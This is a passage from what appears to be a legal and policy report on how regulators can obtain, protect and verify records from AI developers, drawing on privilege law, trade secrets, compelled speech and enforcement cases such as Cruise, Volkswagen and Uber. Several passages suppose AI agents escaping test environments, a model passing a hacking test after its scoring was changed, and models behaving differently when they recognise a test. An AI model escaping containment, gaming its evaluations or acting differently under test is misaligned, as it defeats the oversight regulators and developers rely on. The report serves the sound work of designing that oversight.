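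Neither Article 91 of the AI Act nor the regulation on Commission proceedings mentions privilege. The Commission would probably rely on the Akzo ruling, but no court has applied it to an AI developer. If one did, the AI Office might be able to obtain memos from OpenAI's in-house lawyers, or from a San Francisco law firm whose lawyers cannot practise in Europe.

In the United States, a company that voluntarily shows a privileged document to the government normally loses the privilege, and private plaintiffs can then demand the document too. But under section 1828(x) of title 12 of the US Code, which Congress enacted in 2006, a bank that gives a privileged document to its supervisor keeps the privilege against everyone else. The provision did not cover the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau when it opened in 2011, and banks worried about what they could safely show it. Congress added the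 bureau to the provision in December 2012.

This provision removes the fear of private lawsuits as a reason for refusing. It does not stop the supervisor from using the document against the bank, so a bank may still want to withhold a memo in which its lawyers say it broke the law. It also leaves unclear whether examiners can insist on seeing privileged material. Even so, the provision is a better model for AI than the European rule in the Akzo ruling, which gives investigators more documents but also gives staff a reason to phone the company's lawyer instead of writing, or not to ask for advice at all.

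### Safety tests directed by lawyers

Suppose a developer's law firm hires a team to test whether a new model can break out of its test environment. The contract says the work is meant to help the lawyers give advice. The team finds two ways out and reports them to the law firm, and the developer later tells the regulator that the report is privileged.

American courts disagree about how much a lawyer's involvement protects. In 2014 the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., held in *In re Kellogg Brown & Root* that an internal investigation was privileged if "one of the significant purposes" was to obtain legal advice. The Ninth Circuit, which covers California, asks whether legal advice was the primary purpose. Courts also give some protection to material prepared for an expected lawsuit, but not if the company would have produced much the same document anyway. A court ordered Capital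 One to hand over its consultant's report on the data breach for that reason.

A developer that tests its models before every release would have trouble showing that it ran one of those tests only because of a lawsuit. It would have a stronger claim of privilege over a test that lawyers ordered after an accident, which may be the test the regulator most wants to see. An AI law could avoid this dispute by treating each kind of record separately.

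| Record from the test | Usual American position | Rule in EU competition cases | A suitable rule for an AI law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Settings, scores and transcripts | Disputed if lawyers ordered the test | Open, unless made only to get an outside lawyer's advice | Always open |
| The testers' report on how the model escaped | Disputed | The same | Open, with passages of legal advice removed |
| An engineer's email asking the in-house lawyer what to do | Privileged | Open | Privileged, but the engineer must answer questions about the facts |
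| An outside lawyer's memo on whether the company is liable | Privileged | Privileged if the lawyer can practise in the European Economic Area | Privileged, and still privileged against others if the company chooses to share it |

The suggested rule would remove some protection companies may have now, and a developer could respond by not ordering a test after an accident. The law would therefore have to require that test and any other a developer might prefer to avoid. In return, the company's lawyers could speak freely about the consequences, since the regulator could not see what they wrote about liability without the company's consent.

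### Trade secrets

A trade secret is information that gives a company an advantage because competitors do not know it. A developer may spend months finding the right mixture of training data, and a rival that learned it could skip most of that work. Secrecy gives companies a reason to pay for such research.

Companies can label almost anything secret. Under a 1976 American law, chemical companies had to notify the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) before making a new substance. In 2005 the US Government Accountability Office reported that about 95 percent of these notices included information the companies claimed was confidential. The EPA had the power to challenge the claims but rarely had the staff to do it. Theranos, a blood-testing company, cited trade secrets for years when scientists asked how its machines worked. The machines did not work well, and the company's founder went to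 prison for defrauding investors.

Since Congress amended the chemicals law in 2016, companies have had to justify most secrecy claims when they make them. The EPA must review every claim to hide a chemical's identity and at least a quarter of the others, generally within 90 days. Most claims expire after ten years unless the company renews them. Companies generally can't keep health and safety studies secret, though they can withhold details of how they make the chemical. An AI law could treat safety tests the same way, protecting the training method but not the finding that the model helped users make a weapon. Ten years would be far too long for AI, because few secrets about training a model are likely to matter after three.

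### When disclosure counts as a taking

The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution requires the government to pay for private property that it takes for public use. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto Co.* (1984), the Supreme Court held that this protection can cover trade secrets. Monsanto had given the EPA research on its pesticides in order to register them for sale. The agency wanted to publish some of the data and use it to assess other companies' products.

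The court's answer depended on the law in force when Monsanto submitted each study. Between 1972 and 1978 the law guaranteed confidentiality for data marked as trade secrets, so publishing data submitted in those years could be a taking. Before 1972 there was no such guarantee. After 1978 the law explicitly allowed the EPA to disclose safety data, and Monsanto had accepted those terms in exchange for the right to sell a pesticide. Where there had been a taking, Monsanto could seek compensation but could not block the disclosure.

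In *Philip Morris v. Reilly* (2002), the federal appeals court in Boston stopped Massachusetts from enforcing a law that required cigarette manufacturers to list every ingredient in each brand and allowed the state to publish the lists if this might reduce health risks. In the lead opinion, Judge Juan Torruella held that publication would destroy the value of the recipes and doubted that it would do much for public health. He also found that the state had offered nothing valuable in return, because permission to keep selling a legal product was not enough.

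AI developers' position is between Monsanto's and Philip Morris's, but closer to the cigarette makers' because developers do not need a licence to sell a model in the United States. In 2015 the Supreme Court held that the right to sell raisins was not a special benefit that the government could grant in exchange for property, and distinguished raisins from dangerous pesticides. A state that treats advanced models as dangerous would want a court to compare them with pesticides.

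xAI, the developer of the Grok chatbot, has tested the argument against California's AB 2013. That law requires developers to publish a "high-level summary" of their training data, with no exception for trade secrets. xAI said it would have to reveal "fiercely protected" secrets to competitors without compensation, according to Law360's *XAI Seeks To Block Calif. GenAI Training Data Disclosure Law* (2026). Hattingh (2026), in *xAI's Trade Secrets Challenge and the Future of AI Transparency*, doubts that a general summary would reveal much. A company can say that it filters its data without explaining how. Hattingh also points out that OpenAI and Anthropic had already published theirs.

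In March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block the law while the case continues. He wrote that xAI's "generalizations and hypotheticals" made it hard to find that the company was likely to win, as quoted in Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026). xAI's best argument is that the law covers models released since January 2022, more than two years before California enacted it, so a developer can say it built those models under different rules.

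All three disputes were about publication. A trade secret disclosed only to a regulator keeps its value against competitors, so a confidential demand is much less likely to count as a taking. Hattingh accepts, in xAI's favour, that disclosure to regulators might meet some of the public's need. A legislature could therefore compel companies to disclose far more in confidence than it publishes. It should announce any plan to publish before companies create the records, and keep any promise of secrecy it makes.

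California's SB 53 lets developers redact trade secrets from what they publish, and the state leaves those secrets out of its own public reports, according to Sokhansanj (2026), in *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*. This protects the law from claims like those xAI made against AB 2013, but somebody has to check the redactions, as the EPA found.

### Confidentiality in European proceedings

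The European Commission may hold one company's secrets in a case against another. For example, if it opens proceedings against a developer whose AI agent escaped, its file might include security reports from a rival that had a similar accident. The accused developer has a right to see the evidence, but the rival has a right to keep its methods from a competitor. Articles 8 and 9 of the Commission's July regulation set out how to reconcile these rights.

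Under Article 9, the Commission can make the rival mark its secrets, justify its claim for each document, supply a redacted version and describe what it has removed. If the rival doesn't do this in time, the Commission may treat the material as not confidential. If the Commission rejects a claim, or finds an overriding interest in disclosure, it must tell the rival, which has a week to object. The Commission can then issue a decision with reasons, but must wait at least another week before disclosing anything, during which the rival can ask a court to intervene.

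Under Article 8, the accused developer has no access to the file until the Commission sends its preliminary findings. It then receives every document that the findings mention, with secrets redacted. A small number of named outside lawyers, economists and technical experts can normally see the whole unredacted file, except for the internal papers of the Commission and other authorities. They cannot share what they read with the developer, and the Commission can make them read it on its own premises. Any of them who takes a job with the developer or a competitor during the investigation or within three years after it must report this and confirm that they no longer have the documents.

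In exceptional cases the Commission can withhold a document even from these advisers, if disclosing it would harm its owner more than it would help the defence. That could apply to a file showing how to defeat a model's safeguards, which would be dangerous whoever held it.

These rules work better than a general promise of secrecy because a company that says nothing specific may lose its protection. One weakness is that, in technical cases, an outside expert may see that a rival's log is misleading but be unable to ask the developer's engineers, who know the subject best. The advisers have one week to request a version they can show to the developer, and the Commission will agree only if it is essential to the defence.

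Articles 8 and 9 cover formal proceedings. Material that the AI Office collects before then falls under Article 78 of the AI Act, which requires authorities to request only strictly necessary data, protect it and delete it when they no longer need it.

A confidential file could still become public through a freedom-of-information request. The US Freedom of Information Act exempts trade secrets, confidential commercial information and reports on bank examinations. A separate statute exempts what the FTC obtains by compulsion in an investigation. EU law protects commercial interests and continuing investigations unless there is an overriding public interest in disclosure. Records obtained through a joint demand by many American states are harder to protect, because each state that receives a copy has its own public-records law. An AI law should specify which kinds of record are exempt but allow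 the regulator to publish its findings, because otherwise the exemption could also hide the regulator's own failures.

### Breaches at regulators

Companies have good reason to worry that documents they give regulators will leak. In 2016 hackers broke into the SEC's filing system, found corporate results that were not yet public, and passed them to traders who made more than $4 million, according to the charges. In December 2020 the European Medicines Agency, which was assessing the first Covid-19 vaccines, disclosed that hackers had stolen documents about them. Some appeared online, and the agency said the thieves had altered correspondence before publishing it, in a way that could undermine trust in vaccines.

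Staff can also cause a breach. In 2023 the CFPB revealed that an employee had sent records on about 256,000 consumers to a personal email account.

The closest parallel is a breach at the OCC, the bank supervisor. In 2025 it disclosed that hackers had been reading the emails of around 100 of its officials, some of them since 2023. The emails included sensitive information about banks' finances. JPMorgan and BNY, another large bank, then reportedly cut back on the information they sent the agency electronically. A leak can therefore leave a regulator with less evidence later, even from companies with a legal duty to provide it.

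Developers have security failures too. In early 2023, a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and read employees' discussions of their technology. It is useful to compare the risk to the material where it is with the added risk of making another copy. The added risk is usually small for the minutes of a meeting two years ago, but it may be very large for model weights, which is a reason to examine the weights on the company's premises.

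A regulator can reduce the damage from a breach by holding less information. It could read network logs in the company's office and take only the lines that prove a violation. It should store that material outside its ordinary email system, record who opens each file, and delete the material on a fixed date. The law should also require it to tell the company about a breach within, say, 72 hours, as companies often must when they lose other people's data. Prompt notice would give the company time to fix the weaknesses described in any leaked security reports.

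### Compelled statements

The First Amendment protects Americans from having to speak as well as from censorship. When a law requires a company to publish something, a court first decides how strict a test to apply. Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026), in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws*, describe three:

- For "purely factual and uncontroversial" disclosures about a product, the duty must be reasonably related to a substantial public interest and not unduly burdensome. Most laws pass.
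- For other commercial speech, the duty must directly advance a substantial interest and go no further than necessary.
- For speech that is not commercial, the law must be narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. Laws rarely pass.

The test a court applies often decides the case. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the company that owns the social network X challenged a California law requiring platforms to report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech, extremism and misinformation. A lower court had applied the test that is easiest for a state to meet and upheld the law. The Ninth Circuit applied the strictest test and blocked the reports, because they required companies to take positions on politically charged subjects. It suggested that a state could still require platforms to publish their existing policies. In a settlement the following year, California agreed not to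 enforce the reporting provisions.

The same court also blocked a California requirement that companies assess and report how their online services might harm children. Companies would have had to give these reports to the state attorney general on request, and the law kept them from the public. The court objected to making companies give opinions about harmful content, whoever would read them. So confidentiality, which does much to answer a trade-secret claim, does not necessarily answer a free-speech claim.

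A ruling on climate disclosure has since clarified what companies can be compelled to report. On 9 November 2026 the Ninth Circuit let California require large companies to report emissions from their own operations and from the energy they buy. It blocked requirements to report emissions by suppliers and customers and the financial risks of climate change, as Stempel (2026) reported in *Court blocks California from enforcing climate disclosure laws*. According to Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026), the court reasoned that a company's own past emissions are commercial facts, while figures from other companies are not about its own conduct and a climate-risk report requires predictions and value judgments on a contested subject. The ruling concerns a preliminary injunction, so the trial court could still reach a different result.

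AI laws include duties on both sides of this line. Reporting how many times agents escaped, or how much computing power was used in training, resembles reporting a company's own emissions. A forecast of catastrophic risk looks more like the climate-risk report. A developer could now argue that SB 53's confidential risk summaries are compelled opinions. California could reply that the summaries concern the developer's own systems and need not include political views. A rule requiring developers to report how other companies use their models would face the same problem that defeated the duty to report suppliers' emissions.

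xAI's challenge to the training-data law may settle some of this. Bernal thought that the summaries were probably commercial speech, because they help people compare products. But he applied the middle test, since the Supreme Court has used the easiest one only for misleading advertising, and he warned that xAI had "a distinct possibility" of winning in the end. xAI asked the Ninth Circuit on 18 November to reverse him, and the court had not ruled by 28 November, according to Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*.

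California calls the required summary "classic commercial speech", according to MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026). The Knight Institute, which defends free speech, supports the state. In a brief described in its *xAI v. Bonta* (2026), the institute argues that users cannot make informed decisions while developers control nearly all the information about their systems. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* reports that legal experts fear a broad ruling could affect laws across the country.

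Regulators can lower the risk of a free speech challenge by asking for facts and existing documents. For example, a regulator could request every test of how well a model persuades voters, along with the scores and staff messages about them, instead of ordering the developer to assess whether the model threatens democracy. The developer would not have to write an opinion, and the regulator would probably learn more from what staff wrote before the request.

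### Demands used as punishment

An official can also use a demand to hurt a critic, even if the demand never leads to a case. The recipient pays lawyers, searches years of files and may lose supporters who do not want the government to know their names.

In November 2023 Media Matters, a left-leaning group that monitors the press, reported that advertisements for major brands had appeared beside pro-Nazi posts on X. Several brands stopped advertising there. In May 2025 the FTC, under its new chair, Andrew Ferguson, sent Media Matters a civil investigative demand about possible collusion with advertisers. According to an order of the D.C. Circuit (2025), the federal appeals court in Washington, the demand covered budgets, communications with a wide range of outsiders, and all the group's studies of advertising on social media, with the data and code needed to repeat them.

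The recipient of such a demand normally cannot challenge it in court until the agency seeks to enforce it. Media Matters sued the FTC before that happened and won an injunction in August. In October the appeals court voted two to one against suspending the injunction. The majority observed that "nothing in the Demand" identified the law or conduct the FTC was investigating, according to U.S. Press Freedom Tracker's *Andrew Ferguson targets news media as FTC chair* (2025). The judges added that the agency could still try to prove it would have sent the demand without any wish to retaliate.

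The FTC withdrew the demand in April 2026, saying that a settlement with three advertising agencies had resolved the matter. In May it agreed never to send Media Matters a substantially similar demand. The settlement is some evidence that the FTC had a genuine competition concern about advertising boycotts, but an agency with such a concern can still choose a target, or the breadth of a demand, to punish someone. Because the FTC dropped its appeal, the appeals court never gave a final ruling.

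Two other organisations that rate the reliability of news sites received similar demands. NewsGuard told the FTC that it had produced more than 41,000 pages and attended at least ten working sessions before it petitioned the agency to quash the rest of the demand. The FTC refused, and it also rejected the Global Disinformation Index's objection to a demand for 29 categories of documents. President Trump had dismissed the FTC's two Democratic commissioners in March 2025, so only members of his party judged these petitions. The FTC withdrew both demands on the same day as the one to Media Matters, almost eleven months after the organisations received them.

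Democratic officials have faced the same accusation. New Jersey's attorney general, investigating whether the anti-abortion group First Choice Women's Resource Centers had misled people, subpoenaed records that included its donors' names. On 29 April 2026 the Supreme Court held unanimously that First Choice could challenge the subpoena in federal court without waiting for a state court to enforce it, according to Ropes & Gray's *Supreme Court Reinforces Donor Privacy Protections Permitting Immediate Federal Court Challenge* (2026). Greenfield, Henthorne and colleagues (2026) explain in *First Choice Women's Resource Centers, Inc. v. Davenport* that the demand itself was enough of an injury to sue over, because it could frighten donors away. The American Civil Liberties Union, which supports abortion rights, backed First Choice on this point, according to WHYY's *Supreme Court sides with N.J.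 anti-abortion center raising 1st Amendment fears*.

AI developers can use only part of this protection. They rarely have donors to protect, and handing over the logs of an escaped agent does not reveal anyone's political associations. A developer would do better to argue, like Media Matters, that officials were punishing it for something it had said. A request from July 2025 shows how this might arise. Missouri's attorney general, Andrew Bailey, wrote to Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Meta after some of their chatbots, asked to rank recent presidents on antisemitism, had reportedly put Trump last. Bailey suggested that the answers might be deceptive and asked for internal records on how the companies shaped them. With broader powers, an official like Bailey could have demanded the training data.

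### Safeguards against a hostile government

The broader a regulator's powers, the more useful they would be to a government that wanted to punish a developer for its politics. Lawmakers can reduce this danger by writing limits into the statute, though most of those limits would also slow down an honest regulator.

| Safeguard | What it would prevent | Cost to an honest regulator |
|---|---|---|
| The demand must name the conduct and the legal duty under investigation | Searching a critic's files in the hope of finding something | Little, if the regulator knows its purpose |
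| No demands about the political opinions a model expresses | Pressure to change a chatbot's answers | It may miss a secret programme of political manipulation |
| Career staff must approve the demand and record their reasons | An order from a politician without any evidence | A few days |
| The recipient can go to an independent judge before complying | Months of expense while the agency reviews its own demand | Delay, which may be serious after an accident |
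| Other agencies cannot use the material for unrelated purposes | A safety demand that supplies a tax or immigration case | It may have to ignore evidence of another offence |
| The agency pays the recipient's legal costs if a court finds retaliation | Harassment of organisations that cannot afford a lawsuit | None, unless a court finds against it |

The limit on political opinions needs an exception. A developer might secretly train a model to favour one candidate, and a regulator should be able to investigate that if the law forbids it. The statute could allow such a demand only with a judge's approval and evidence of concealment. Those conditions would have excluded an inquiry based only on an answer an official disliked.

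Early access to a judge protects the company best, but it also gives every company a way to delay. After an attack by an escaped AI agent, three months of argument about an official's motives could leave the regulator without the logs it needs to prevent another attack. Delay did no comparable harm in the Media Matters and First Choice cases, because nobody was in danger while the judges considered the files.

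The law could require evidence to be secured before a judge decides whether the regulator may read it. On the day of the demand, the company would give an encrypted copy of the logs to a court-appointed custodian, and the regulator would not have the key. A judge would have ten days to decide whether the company had produced real evidence of retaliation, such as public threats by the official who signed the demand. Without such evidence, the regulator would receive the key at once, even if the company appealed. With it, the regulator would have to show that it would have sent the same demand to a company it had no dispute with. Model weights could stay with the company under a preservation order.

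## Detecting incomplete and false answers

Once a company has run out of legal objections, it has to answer, and the regulator has to find out whether the answer is complete and true. Companies have left out the most important fact, interpreted loosely worded questions too literally, overwhelmed officials with documents, delivered late and made false statements. Regulators have rarely discovered that an answer was incomplete or false just by reading it.

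### What Cruise left out

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a hit-and-run driver in San Francisco knocked a pedestrian into the path of a driverless taxi owned by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi ran over her and stopped, then tried to pull over with her still underneath, dragging her about 20 feet at up to 7 miles an hour.

According to a law firm's investigation, whose findings Cruise published, more than 100 Cruise employees knew about the dragging by the next morning, including some who briefed officials that day. Staff planned to play a 45-second video and let it "speak for itself", assuming officials would ask about what they saw. In three of the meetings, a bad internet connection probably kept officials from seeing the video properly, and nobody from Cruise mentioned the dragging aloud. The California DMV, which licensed the taxis, gives an account less favorable to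 Cruise. According to its *Order of Suspension* (2023), the footage its officials saw ended when the taxi first stopped.

Cruise's written reports are easier to judge. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal car safety regulator, required Cruise to report the crash within a day and describe what happened before, during and after it. Cruise did not mention in that report, or in another it filed on 11 October, that its car had dragged a pedestrian. It first described the dragging in a report on 3 November, according to NHTSA's *Consent Order*. Yet Cruise had given NHTSA the full video on 3 October, so from the first day the agency had both an incomplete report and the video showing what it left out.

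The California agencies found out from other officials. The DMV learned of the second movement from another agency, which a DMV spokesperson told CalMatters (2023) was NHTSA. Cruise had told the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which also regulated the taxis, by phone that the car stopped immediately on impact. On 11 October, CPUC staff learned from the DMV that a longer video existed. They received it on 19 October, two weeks after asking for video of the crash, according to the CPUC's *Joint Assigned Commissioner’s and Assigned Administrative Law Judge’s Ruling* (2023).

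The DMV suspended Cruise's permit. Cruise later paid $1.5 million to settle with NHTSA and, according to Claims Journal (2024), $112,500 to settle with the CPUC. It also admitted filing a false report to influence a federal investigation and agreed to a $500,000 criminal fine (U.S. Attorney's Office, *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*).

The law firm found no proof that anyone at Cruise meant to mislead officials in the meetings. Cruise later admitted the criminal charge, but that charge concerned the written report, so the finding can still be true. A regulator shouldn't have to establish intent before it can penalise an omission like this one. The CPUC doesn't have to, because a company can break its rules by leaving out an essential fact, whatever the motive.

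### Literal answers and floods of pages

The best-known example in American law of a literally true but misleading answer came from Samuel Bronston, a film producer whose company had gone bankrupt. A lawyer asked him under oath whether he had any Swiss bank accounts, and he truthfully said no. The lawyer then asked whether he had ever had one. Bronston replied that "the company had an account there for about six months". This was also true, but prosecutors later showed that he had personally held an account in Geneva for nearly five years. In 1973 the Supreme Court overturned his perjury conviction. It held that the lawyer should have noticed that Bronston had not answered the question, and should have asked it again.

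A developer could do the same with the question "Has any agent left its test environment?" If its engineers use "test environment" to mean the company's whole internal network, the developer might answer no even though an agent had reached the payroll system. A regulator can avoid this by asking about something it can observe, such as every connection an agent made to a computer outside the test. It can also require the company to state how it understood any unclear term. Article 91 gives Europe some protection against Bronston's tactic, because the Commission can fine a provider for misleading answers as well as incorrect ones.

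The opposite problem is a delivery too large to review. In 2010, the commission that Congress had set up to investigate the financial crisis asked the investment bank Goldman Sachs for documents and interviews, and received about 2.5 billion pages. The commission's chair, Phil Angelides, complained publicly that Goldman had dumped material on it while failing to answer specific questions, and the commission issued a subpoena. Goldman said it was cooperating. The size of the delivery alone doesn't prove obstruction, because a very broad request can also produce a huge number of pages without any bad faith.

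### A false statement and a faulty count

When Facebook asked the European Commission to approve its purchase of WhatsApp in August 2014, officials wanted to know whether the company could combine the two services' data. Facebook said in its application, and again in reply to an information request, that it could not reliably match the accounts of people who used both. Two years later, WhatsApp announced new terms that allowed users' phone numbers to be linked with their Facebook identities.

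The Commission then investigated and found that automatic matching had already been technically possible in 2014 and that Facebook staff knew it. Facebook admitted breaking the rules, and in May 2017 the Commission fined it €110 million (*Commission fines Facebook €110 million for providing misleading information about WhatsApp takeover*, 2017). Facebook's own product exposed the false statement, so a company that never used the capability might never have been caught.

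As a precaution, the Commission also assessed the merger in 2014 on the assumption that Facebook could match the accounts. It concluded that it would approve the deal anyway, so the false answer did not change the outcome. An AI regulator could do the same with claims it can't check. If a developer asserts that a model cannot plan a cyberattack, the regulator can ask whether the safeguards would be adequate if the model could.

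TikTok's error seems to have been honest. In July 2023 Ofcom asked how many people were using Family Pairing, a feature that links a parent's account to a teenager's, because it wanted to publish the figure in a report on child safety. TikTok answered on 4 September, after an extension. On 31 October Ofcom asked it to confirm that the figures were accurate. On 10 November one of TikTok's teams noticed anomalies in the system that produced them. Three days later, TikTok replied to Ofcom and asked it to keep the data confidential, but did not mention any doubts about their accuracy. It admitted the problem only on 1 December, and Ofcom had to remove the data from a report it published two weeks later.

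Ofcom received corrected data from TikTok on 28 March 2024, nearly seven months after the first answer, and the data covered February 2024 instead of the spring of 2023. Ofcom's *How video-sharing platforms protect children from encountering harmful videos* reports that they put the share of TikTok's British teenage users with Family Pairing switched on at 4 to 5 percent. The original figures had been too low and made TikTok look worse than it was, which is good evidence that nobody had invented them. Ofcom's *Final Decision* (2024) nevertheless imposed a penalty of £1.875 million, reduced from £2.5 million because TikTok settled. Ofcom objected to TikTok's three weeks of silence as well as the error.

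The TikTok team that spotted the anomalies told a second team on 18 November, so whoever replied to Ofcom on 13 November may not have known about them. Ofcom had asked the right question, but TikTok had no reliable way to get it to the people who could answer.

### Volkswagen's tests and Uber's locked computers

Volkswagen gave regulators false evidence by fitting its diesel cars with software that recognised official emissions tests and switched the pollution controls fully on. In normal driving, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides, according to *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations*, a release by California's air regulator, CARB. Volkswagen had sold such cars in the United States since the 2009 model year, and the official tests had not detected the excess emissions.

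Researchers at West Virginia University, working with a nonprofit group, found Volkswagen's excess emissions in 2014 by measuring exhaust from cars on the road. The EPA (2015) acknowledged that the agencies began investigating after this. For more than a year, Volkswagen blamed technical faults and unusual driving conditions. It also recalled cars for a software update, but California's staff tested the update and found that it did little. Volkswagen admitted that it had installed software to detect emissions tests only after the agencies made clear, in September 2015, that they would not approve its 2016 diesel models without a proper explanation.

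Uber, the ride-hailing company, tried to keep investigators from seeing its records at all. From 2015, staff at its San Francisco headquarters could remotely lock computers in foreign offices during a police or tax raid. ICIJ, a consortium of investigative journalists, later found from leaked documents that executives had cut off access during raids in at least six countries. As police arrived in Amsterdam, chief executive Travis Kalanick wrote, "Please hit the kill switch ASAP". Uber said its security procedures were a normal way to protect company and customer data. The legitimate need to lock a stolen laptop does not explain locking computers when officials arrive with a warrant.

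During a tax raid on Uber in Montreal in May 2015, a manager told an investigator that engineers in San Francisco were encrypting the files, according to a La Presse report translated in the forum thread *During Canada tax raid, Uber “remotely encrypted corporate data”*. The investigators seized phones and computers. Uber challenged the warrants and lost, and the Supreme Court of Canada rejected its appeal in 2017, according to iPhone in Canada's *Supreme Court Rejects Uber’s Appeal of Revenu Quebec Financial Data Seizure* (2017).

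### Certificates and lists of records

A regulator can start with the easiest check, which is requiring a named officer to sign for the answer. In its decision, Ofcom said it expects a large company to cross-check its data and have senior managers review them before it replies. A signature makes one person responsible for meeting that expectation. If a Cruise executive had needed to certify that the crash report was complete, any of more than 100 colleagues could have told them about the dragging.

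The certificate should cover how the company arrived at the answer, since an officer can sincerely sign a figure that a broken system produced. It could state:

- which systems and people the company searched, and how
- who supplied each answer and who checked it
- how the company understood any unclear term
- which figures it could not verify

It should also commit the company to reporting a suspected error within, say, two working days, even if it doesn't yet know the cause. TikTok had planned to wait until it had the right numbers. NHTSA's crash-reporting order gives companies until the middle of the following month to report new information about a crash, which would be too slow if an AI agent were still loose on other companies' networks.

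Certificates do little to stop somebody who is willing to lie. At HealthSouth, an American hospital company, executives certified false accounts after a 2002 law made that a crime. Several of its finance chiefs pleaded guilty, but a jury acquitted the chief executive, who said that subordinates had deceived him. His acquittal is a good reason to have both the person in charge and the person who ran the test or database sign the certificate.

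Before the company produces any records, the regulator can ask for a list of the systems that hold relevant ones, with the number of records in each, the dates they cover and how long the company keeps them. This commits the company to an account of what exists before it knows which records the regulator will choose. It also makes sending an excessive number of records a less useful tactic for the company, because officials can pick what they need from the list.

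The list itself may show signs that it is incomplete. If a developer numbers its safety tests and the list jumps from 211 to 215, the developer should explain what happened to the three in between. It should also explain why a test appears in its published risk report but not on the list, or why one month has half the usual number of alerts. There may be an innocent reason, such as a test that staff set up and never ran, but the regulator at least has a specific question to ask.

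### Comparing accounts

The Cruise case is a good reason to let agencies compare what a company has told each of them. California already required Cruise to send the CPUC copies of the collision reports it owed the DMV, but sharing those reports could not reveal differences between a phone call to one agency and a video shown to another. OpenAI has faced questions about its escaped agents from the European Commission, the FTC and state attorneys general. If their laws let them share the replies for checking, a company that told two of them different stories would run a much bigger risk of being caught. However, every additional agency that sees a document may leak it.

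Outsiders' records, such as a victim's logs or a cloud provider's bills, are better still, because the company did not write them. The AI Office can request these records but not compel them, since Article 91 covers only model providers. It can also reread a company's old assurances when the company launches a product or publishes research, as somebody eventually did with Facebook's statement.

Interviews can explain why an answer was wrong. The law firm that investigated Cruise interviewed 88 employees and contractors and reviewed more than 200,000 documents. It found that staff had decided to wait for officials to ask about the dragging, which it could not have learned from the video and the written reports. The firm blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators, among other things. Because Cruise had hired the firm, a regulator would want to interview some of these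 people itself.

Officials learn most by separately asking people at different levels the same question. A manager may say that a model passed its hacking test, while the engineer who ran the test remembers that the model failed twice and passed after someone changed the scoring. Asking each person what they had expected the regulator to request also helps. The CPUC ordered Cruise to file a verified statement and send people who could answer questions about it under oath. An employee may still be cautious with a company lawyer present, and honest people remember events differently, so interviews work best when officials have the records in front of them.

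### Inspections, measurements and whistleblowers

Uber showed that an unannounced inspection achieves little if someone in another country controls the company's computers. Inspectors should therefore secure the administrator accounts before they look at any files. European competition inspectors similarly have companies block the email accounts of people under investigation. In 2012 the European Commission fined the Czech energy company EPH €2.5 million for letting one such account be unblocked and diverting incoming emails during an inspection.

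Most of an AI developer's evidence would be on rented computers in data centres. The law could let a regulator order the cloud provider to copy the relevant storage the moment inspectors enter the developer's premises, and to keep the copy until the inspectors have a right to read it. The developer could then not withhold that evidence by locking its computers remotely. The AI Office, which has no general right of entry, would need new powers for this.

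Independent measurement is the only one of these checks that doesn't depend on the company's statements or records. The researchers who caught Volkswagen needed only cars and portable equipment. The EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations* shows how the agency changed its own testing afterward. On 25 September 2015, a week after its first formal notice to the company, the EPA announced that it would screen for software that cheats emissions tests, and officials declined to tell manufacturers what the new tests involved. The screening led to a second notice on 2 November, about larger engines that emitted up to nine times the limit.

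A language model may also behave differently when it recognises a test, whether or not its developer intended it to. A regulator can check for this by sending the same requests through ordinary customer accounts and through the developer's evaluator access, then comparing the replies. It should pay for the customer accounts in a way that doesn't reveal who it is. The regulator also needs some access to the model's internals, because Goyal, Cen and Ho found that an auditor who saw only predictions could not tell when a developer had substituted the answer to a different input.

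Outsiders cannot run the equivalent of a road test on a model that the developer keeps in-house. Measurements also show that something is wrong but not why, so Volkswagen was able to make excuses for more than a year. The American agencies ended the excuses by withholding an approval the company needed, but AI developers need no such approval to release a model in the United States.

Whistleblowers can reveal what the other methods miss, because they know what the company decided to hide. The leak about Uber came from Mark MacGann, formerly its chief lobbyist in Europe, and reporters published it in 2022, seven years after the Montreal raid. A regulator would want to hear from such a person much sooner. According to Mätzler, the AI Office now has a whistleblower tool for reporting possible breaches of the AI Act, a complaint tool, and a separate channel for companies that build products on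 others' models.

Companies that build on a model may be especially useful informants, since they can notice a change in its behaviour that the developer never announced. An employee can help even more by identifying the document that the regulator should have requested. The regulator shouldn't treat the tip as proof, because the employee may be mistaken or may have seen only part of the evidence. It also has to protect the source. If only four people know about a spreadsheet and the regulator demands that spreadsheet alone, the company can narrow its search for the source to those four. The regulator could instead demand every spreadsheet of test results from that quarter, which would include the one it wants without drawing attention to them.

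### How many records to check

A regulator cannot check every record, but a fairly small random sample can show whether a large collection has many errors. Suppose 200 of a developer's 20,000 incident reports, or 1 percent, leave out something important. The chance that a randomly chosen report is sound is 0.99, and the chance that two are both sound is 0.99 × 0.99. In general, if a share *p* of the records is defective, a random sample of *n* records misses all the defects with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

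If 1 percent of reports contain errors, a regulator that checks 100 at random has about a 37 percent chance (0.99¹⁰⁰) of finding none of them. With 299 reports, the chance falls just below 5 percent. The same formula gives the sample sizes needed for other error rates.

| Share of records that are defective | Sample for a 95% chance of catching at least one | Sample for a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|
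| 5% | 59 | 90 |
| 1% | 299 | 459 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,603 |

To have 95 percent confidence of finding at least one error, the sample size should be about 3 divided by the error rate. The total number of records hardly matters as long as it is much larger than the sample. At a 1 percent error rate, a sample of 299 reports would work almost as well for two million reports as for 20,000.

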